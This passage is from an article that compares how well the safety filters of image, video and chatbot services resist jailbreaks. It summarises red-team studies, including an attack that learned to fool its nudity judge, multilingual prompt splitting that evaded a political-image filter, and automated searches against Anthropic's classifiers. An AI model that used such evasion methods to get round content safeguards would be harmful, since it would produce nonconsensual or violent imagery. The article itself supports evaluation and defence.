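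| Type of harm | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 11.2% | 47.0% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 31.0% | 21.3% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 7.4% | 9.0% |

Between the two OpenAI models, the success rate for nudity fell by three quarters, while the rates for self-injury and graphic violence rose. The increases are less certain than the fall because a different language model wrote the prompts for those two categories on DALL·E 3, and the number of attempts varied by model and category. People also disagree more about these categories than about nudity, since the verdict may depend on whether a red liquid looks like blood. Still, the gap on Nano Banana 2 between self-injury (47.0%) and nudity (9.5%) is too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

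OpenAI offers developers two moderation levels for GPT-Image-2. The figures above come from the stricter one, which is the default, and Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the other as much more permissive. Leonardo.ai produced confirmed nudity for 40.1% of prompts while the search was still running.

### What happened to the older attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues also reran older image attacks, which is the closest thing to a test of whether published jailbreaks keep working. Three of them, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, still succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests on the older open models for which their designers had reported similar rates. All three scored zero on DALL·E 3, according to both the method's own judge and a human judge. Of 2,048 stored prompts from another attack, DREAM, 0.8% got through DALL·E 3 according to the AI judge, and none got through GPT-Image-2.

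Commercial filters therefore stop many published attacks, but a lower success rate doesn't always mean a better filter. RPG-RT, the image attack that Lee and colleagues adapted to compare with SceneSplit, reportedly succeeded 31% of the time on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran it with its usual judge, a nudity detector called NudeNet, it appeared to succeed on 17 of 33 prompts. Rescoring the 990 images with a better judge left three successes. The attack had learned to trigger the detector without producing the forbidden images.

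Common judges can both miss explicit pictures and flag ones that are not explicit. On the four services in the comparison, NudeNet found only 5% to 24% of the pictures that people had labelled as explicit. InternVL2 found most of them, but between 65% and 81% of the pictures it flagged were not explicit. Even the model that White Circle chose overcounted, rating 24.4% of prompts as successful on DALL·E 3, where people confirmed 13.3%. Repeating a test later with a different judge therefore cannot show whether a filter improved.

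White Circle's labels also warrant some caution. Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures themselves and agreed only moderately on nudity, and their company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. However, the team counted only explicit violations, not borderline ones, which lowers its attack success rates.

One experiment separated the filter's effect from the judge's by running the same moderation software around an open generator at a lenient cut-off and a strict one. Two attacks trained against the lenient cut-off succeeded on 13.0% and 8.3% of pictures at that setting and on none at the strict cut-off. Training them directly against the strict cut-off also failed, because they had too few successes to learn from. RISE still succeeded on 2.9% of prompts at the strict cut-off. A stricter cut-off can therefore block every stored attack in a test and still be vulnerable to a more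 persistent search.

The experiment did not measure how many harmless requests the strict cut-off refuses. Some evidence of such refusals comes from customers. In *Nano Banana Pro suddenly blocking non-NSFW ecommerce underwear images with IMAGE_SAFETY error*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who makes product photographs for an underwear business reports that every picture now fails, although the same prompts worked before. Customers would see this if Google had tightened the filter without announcing it, but one complaint doesn't establish that Google did so.

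### Outside tests of live services

Other groups have tested live services with ordinary requests and no automated search. In October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 requests for hateful videos to four video tools. Each tool produced videos for at least 40% of the requests, and Sora 2 refused the most, at 60%.

Sora 2's 40% comes from only 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. It is also not an attack success rate, because a service may accept a hateful request and return something mild. Still, the accepted requests did not need a sophisticated method. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the 2026 versions of these tools, and Sora 2 has been withdrawn, so its result can't be compared with a newer version's.

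Tests from 2026 mostly concern still images. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (2026) describes a study of three versions of ChatGPT that used the same image generator. The researchers wrote 240 requests for political scenes involving 36 real public figures, such as an elected leader holding an extremist symbol. ChatGPT blocked all 240 when they were written in plain English. When the researchers described the people and symbols indirectly and split the descriptions across several languages, up to 86% of the requests succeeded on one version, and 76% and 68% on the others. When they chose the languages at random, the success rate stayed below 32%.

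The political filter seems to have depended on recognising a link between a name and a symbol, and it missed that link when the two were in different languages. A service could translate the whole prompt into one language before checking it. The study also gives a reason not to measure durability with plain requests alone, since a service that blocks all of them may have a strong filter or one that recognises only their wording.

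On services that host open models, the problem is often that there is no filter. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tried the nine most popular image editors on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run open models. Seven complied with a direct request to make a clothed person topless. AI Forensics then set up decoy editing pages that recorded requests without generating anything. The pages received more than 1,000 requests in seven days, of which 73% were sexual, and 83% of those asked to undress someone.

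About 61% of all requests to those pages were therefore attempts to undress a person. With violations that common, even a rough filter would make few mistaken refusals relative to correct ones. If it caught 95% of the undressing requests and wrongly blocked 1% of the others, more than 99% of its refusals would be correct, compared with 32% on a service where one request in 200 breaks a rule. The trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals is a real problem for large commercial services, but it is a weak reason for having no filter on pages like these.

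### What companies changed after failures

Companies respond to failures that become public. After Sora 2 launched, users made videos of dead celebrities and of living people who had not agreed to appear. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate. It also strengthened its protections for voices and likenesses after the actor Bryan Cranston complained that the service had reproduced his. Both changes came after a person or estate with enough influence noticed the videos and objected. Private individuals without that influence would have had to rely on the classifier and the reporting button.

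By March 2026, OpenAI had described a more complete set of controls for Sora 2 than any other video service had for its own product, but it withdrew Sora 2 about a month later. Outside researchers had almost no time to test the later safeguards, and there is no public record of whether they worked. OpenAI reportedly plans to revive Sora. If it does, rerunning the 2025 attacks on the new version would be the first real test of whether a major video service's safeguards hold up over time.

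In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard reported that small changes to a widely known kind of prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images (InternetUA, *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок*, 2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the prompt an entirely innocent instruction with very bad results. It did not ask for such content, so an input filter had nothing to detect, and the output checks let the images through.

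OpenAI added safeguards against this type of prompt after the BBC asked about it. Mindgard's researchers then said they had found other ways round the new restrictions. The account doesn't include success rates from before or after the fix, which would still be a real improvement if an attack now took a day of work instead of a minute. But the fix covered only this type of prompt, and the output filter that had missed the pictures remained the last defence against other types.

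Repairs of this kind still matter, because many people who misuse image generators are probably not determined enough to run 4,000 requests. A study that Google released in July 2026 surveyed internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). Of those who admitted having made nude images with AI, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. The study concluded that compulsory safeguards could deter some of this abuse.

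Companies might fix problems sooner if testers reported them through a regular channel. White Circle shared its results with some AI laboratories through personal contacts. It plans to publish its attack code, but not its strategies or final prompts, so that developers can reproduce the test. Its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent testing because, he says, the laboratories now set their own standards and publish their own results. White Circle would be a natural candidate to do that testing, though this doesn't make his argument wrong. The developer and the outside tester reported opposing results for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which readers can't easily compare because each chose its own requests and judge.

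### The record of text classifiers

Companies have tested filters for chatbots much more thoroughly than filters for video models. In early 2025 Anthropic published results for its Constitutional Classifiers, two filters that check a user's question and the chatbot's answer against written rules, mainly about dangerous weapons. The company ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding weaknesses. The full prize required a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours.

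The version that held up through two months of private testing refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more lenient version to the public, with eight questions and 339 participants, more than had attacked the earlier one. Within about a week, four of them had got past the filters on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic described a successor in January 2026. Attackers had learned to spread harmful information among harmless passages, much as scene splitting spreads out an event, so the new classifier evaluates each answer together with the preceding conversation. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

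The next month, the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against the original Constitutional Classifiers. The attack needs to know only whether the filter flagged each attempt, which is similar to the feedback that video services give. Like RISE, it has the drawback of triggering many flags while it searches. The institute's researchers recommended monitoring patterns across many requests because the individual prompts are hard to stop.

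These results do not by themselves show that text filters are better than video filters. A universal jailbreak has to get a chatbot to answer a whole set of questions in useful detail, while in tests of video attacks each clip that breaks a rule counts as a success. A chatbot filter that stops every universal jailbreak may still let through isolated answers. Anthropic's rules also cover a narrow subject on which experts largely agree, whereas a video service has to enforce rules about nudity, violence, likenesses, hate and deception.

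Some of the difference comes from effort. Anthropic paid people to attack one system for months and changed it in response, while most published attacks on video services used a few hundred requests and a small query budget. A video company could run a similar bounty on a single rule, such as the ban on sexual videos of real people, and test each version with the same judge and requests. Testers would need to use consenting participants or invented faces, since a successful attack depicting a real person without consent would itself cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

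For text models, Anthropic measured a 0.05% refusal rate on ordinary traffic, but OpenAI's figures for harmless videos that Sora 2 blocked come only from adversarial tests.
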